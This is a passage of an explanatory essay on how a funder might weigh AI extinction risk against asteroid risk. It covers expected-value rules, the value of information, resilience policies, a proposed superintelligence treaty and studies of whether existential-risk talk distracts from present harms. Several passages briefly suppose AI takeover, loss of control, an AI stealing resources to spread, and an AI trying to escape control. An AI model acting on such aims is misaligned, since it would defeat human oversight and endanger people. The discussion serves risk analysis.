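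### When the AI project might do harm

So far, the AI project has always done some good. But the foundation officer with a $1 million grant to make also had to consider that safety research might encourage companies to build more dangerous systems.

Suppose the project will either cut the AI risk by 1 per cent of its size or raise it by the same amount. If the AI risk is 0.4 per cent, the project beats the asteroid project when its chance of helping is above about 50.6 per cent. If the AI risk is 10 per cent, that chance only has to be above about 50.03 per cent. But a higher AI risk also increases the harm from a project that is more likely to backfire than to help. With a 40 per cent chance of helping and an AI risk of 10 per cent, the project causes 1.66 million additional deaths in expectation.

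If nobody can narrow the chance that it helps beyond somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, most of the rules change their answer.

| Rule | AI project sure to help | 40–60% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Average the estimates | AI | Asteroid |
| Plan for the worst estimate | AI | Asteroid |
| Minimax regret | AI | Asteroid, barely |
| Avoid unknown odds in one's own contribution | Asteroid | Asteroid |
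| Robust decision making | Depends on the standard | Asteroid |
| Split among worldviews | Both | Doubtful |

The averaging result assumes that the funder's beliefs centre on 50 per cent, which leaves the AI project with no expected benefit. Under minimax regret, the choice is almost a tie, because the largest possible regret is 1.656 million lives for the asteroid project and 1.664 million for the AI project. Splitting the money is doubtful because people who may tolerate spending they think is wasted have much less reason to tolerate spending they think might kill them.

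Better evidence could reverse these answers again. If it moved the range to 40–70 per cent, averaging and minimax regret would both favour the AI project, but someone who plans for the worst would still refuse it.

### What the odds leave out

A probability of extinction doesn't show the risk's tractability, meaning how much anyone can do about it. RAND found no credible way to stop a supervolcano, for instance, so money for prevention would achieve nothing. The tractability of AI risk is at least as uncertain as the risk itself, since the 1 per cent in the example and Kosonen's estimate of what $1 billion would achieve are both guesses.

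How much to spend on a danger also depends on how much others already spend on it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that the world spends relatively little on asteroids because a strike is so improbable, and they think this is sensible. But when few people work on a danger, there may be cheap ways to reduce it that nobody has tried. Funders should therefore compare what the next million dollars would achieve on each danger, and spending it on an improbable one can still be worthwhile.

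The money available for AI has grown very quickly. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that one funder could pay for the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk with tens of millions of dollars a year, and that returns would fall sharply beyond that. By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Spread over ten years, that would be more than 25 times the top of Karnofsky's range each year. By his rule of thumb, 25 times the money would do only about 2.6 times as much good, although the field is larger now and can probably use more money well than it could in 2016.

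The $25 billion is a commitment, not a record of spending, and "resilience" can include much work that has little to do with extinction. Comparable totals for asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics are hard to compile because a government may pay for a telescope or a vaccine factory for several reasons. So a funder is probably better off asking what a particular laboratory or observatory would do with another grant.

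#### Learning more

A funder can also spend money on finding out which project is better. Suppose she thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 0.4 per cent, and is sure that the AI project would help. Without research, she chooses the AI project and saves about 166,000 people in expectation. If she could first learn which estimate was right, she would switch to the asteroid project if the risk turned out to be tiny, and would save about 168,000 in expectation, only about 1 per cent more.

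Learning whether the project helps or harms is worth far more. If the AI risk is 10 per cent and the project is equally likely to lower it to 9.9 per cent or raise it to 10.1 per cent, she funds the asteroid work instead and saves 4,150 people. If she could find out in advance which it would do, she would fund the AI project whenever it helped and save about 4.15 million people in expectation. It makes sense for a funder in this position to spend less on another survey of extinction probabilities and more on finding out how safety research affects AI companies' behaviour.

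*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office also have to divide limited resources among many risks. It argues that loss of control deserves study even if it is unlikely, as long as the uncertainty about it is large enough, and that understanding it better is itself a safeguard. The argument seems right for research, which is cheap, but it wouldn't justify a measure that costs a large share of the economy.

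The tools for learning more about the risk are still poor. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts that focused on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. They explain that engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents since the 1970s by breaking an accident into smaller failures and putting a probability on each. This method depends on listing the ways a reactor might fail, and general-purpose AI systems operate in too many settings for anyone to make such a list. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and experts disagree about what qualifies. Most studies of catastrophic AI risk remain descriptive, which makes them hard to use for deciding between projects.

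#### Waiting

An AI catastrophe could happen before the research is finished. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the next 20 years, and the funder needs five years to learn how large it is. Waiting would give up a quarter of the AI project's benefit, or about 41,500 lives, to gain about 2,000, so she should fund the project now. But if she doesn't know whether the project would help or harm, waiting five years to find out would still save about 3.1 million people in expectation at an AI risk of 10 per cent, compared with 4,150 from funding asteroid work today.

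Richards and colleagues are more relaxed about waiting. They argue that an AI would need people until machines ran the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping that keep it going. People could notice the danger and intervene at each step towards that economy. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by an AI that wants to survive. It is weaker against a terrorist who uses AI to design a germ, because the terrorist doesn't need an automated economy. It also assumes that people will notice the danger, but OpenAI took months to discover some of its own incidents in 2026.

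### Policies that help at any level of risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with many estimates of AI risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They would reject restrictions on AI development and doubt that a government can ask people who benefit from openly released models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

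People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still support the same policy. Better software security, for example, protects hospitals from ordinary criminals and might also stop an AI system from stealing what it needs to spread.

But if a policy must be worth its cost even when the risk is negligible, preventing extinction cannot count in its favor. The AI project in the example would fail this test however dangerous AI turned out to be, unless it had other benefits. In effect, the test leads to the same choice as the funder's extreme aversion to unknown odds. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a government must justify limits on freedom is a good reason to apply the test to restrictions, but a weaker one to apply it to research grants, which don't limit anyone's freedom.

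Their later work takes AI's potential to change society more seriously, while still emphasising institutions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were enormously important but did not behave like a rival species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change.

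Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. An AI might discover drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly everything tend to ignore this delay, and people who point it out often stop there. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how to make the trials faster while keeping them safe.

They favour a broad portfolio of defences against AI risk, with alignment as only one part. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on every developer aligning its systems or on keeping the technology from people who would misuse it. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people discuss building and aligning AI in detail but say little about preparing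 society for it. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion may make resilience less neglected, depending on what it pays for.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its later options open. Their strategy is not meant to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

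### Dangers that need something more expensive

Resilience works best against harms that leave people able to recover. Spare transformers help after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, and good hospitals help in an epidemic. If a superhuman AI takes control and keeps it, recovery may be impossible. People who expect this want measures to prevent it, some of which would be very wasteful if that expectation is wrong.

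The clearest example is a treaty that would ban any work that makes material progress toward artificial superintelligence. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), wrongly refusing to sign could result in human extinction, while wrongly signing would deprive countries of economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and might leave them behind any country that cheats. A treaty therefore fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but a government that applied only their test would have no treaty even if the danger were real.

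The philosopher Huw Price (2024) would put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

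Price treats AI risk like a possible heart attack, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI more like a criminal conviction. Both analogies can be right because they apply to different decisions. An emergency room tests a patient with chest pain on slight evidence, but surgeons want much more evidence before they operate. Similarly, slight evidence can justify studying AI risk and testing new models without justifying a worldwide ban.

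This suggests preparing expensive measures before deciding whether to use them. Governments could work out how to verify a treaty, train inspectors and agree in advance what evidence would trigger a pause. This preparation would cost little compared with a pause and would save time if the evidence became alarming. It would still fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to react, or if the people in charge ignored the trigger.

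Price's account of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how they might ignore it. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the booster rockets, foresaw a catastrophic failure six months before the launch in January 1986. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead, and their managers at first agreed. A NASA official then asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100.

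Warnings from people who want to halt AI deserve a serious hearing, but they are asking for something far more expensive than the launch delay the *Challenger* engineers requested, and on less specific evidence. The engineers knew exactly which part might fail and asked to wait for warmer weather, while people who want to halt AI can't say what would fail or how long the halt should last.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

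Richards and colleagues fear that talk of human extinction from AI will distract from present harms, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and regulators, academics and the public have limited attention.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested part of this fear. The participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All then rated different effects of AI.

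The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result pointed the other way, but it is weak evidence. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

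Other evidence counts against a general distraction effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. Attention to immediate AI harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has increased.

The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but a minister's time and a research council's budget are limited, and a million dollars given to one laboratory can't also go to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

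Richards and colleagues also describe cases in which a rule against one danger could make another worse. Limits on the open release of models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also protect monopolies and make AI companies harder to scrutinise. People would then have to choose between the two aims, however much they cared about both. Other measures avoid this conflict. Richards and colleagues support research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, which would help against today's scams and might also reveal a system trying to escape control.
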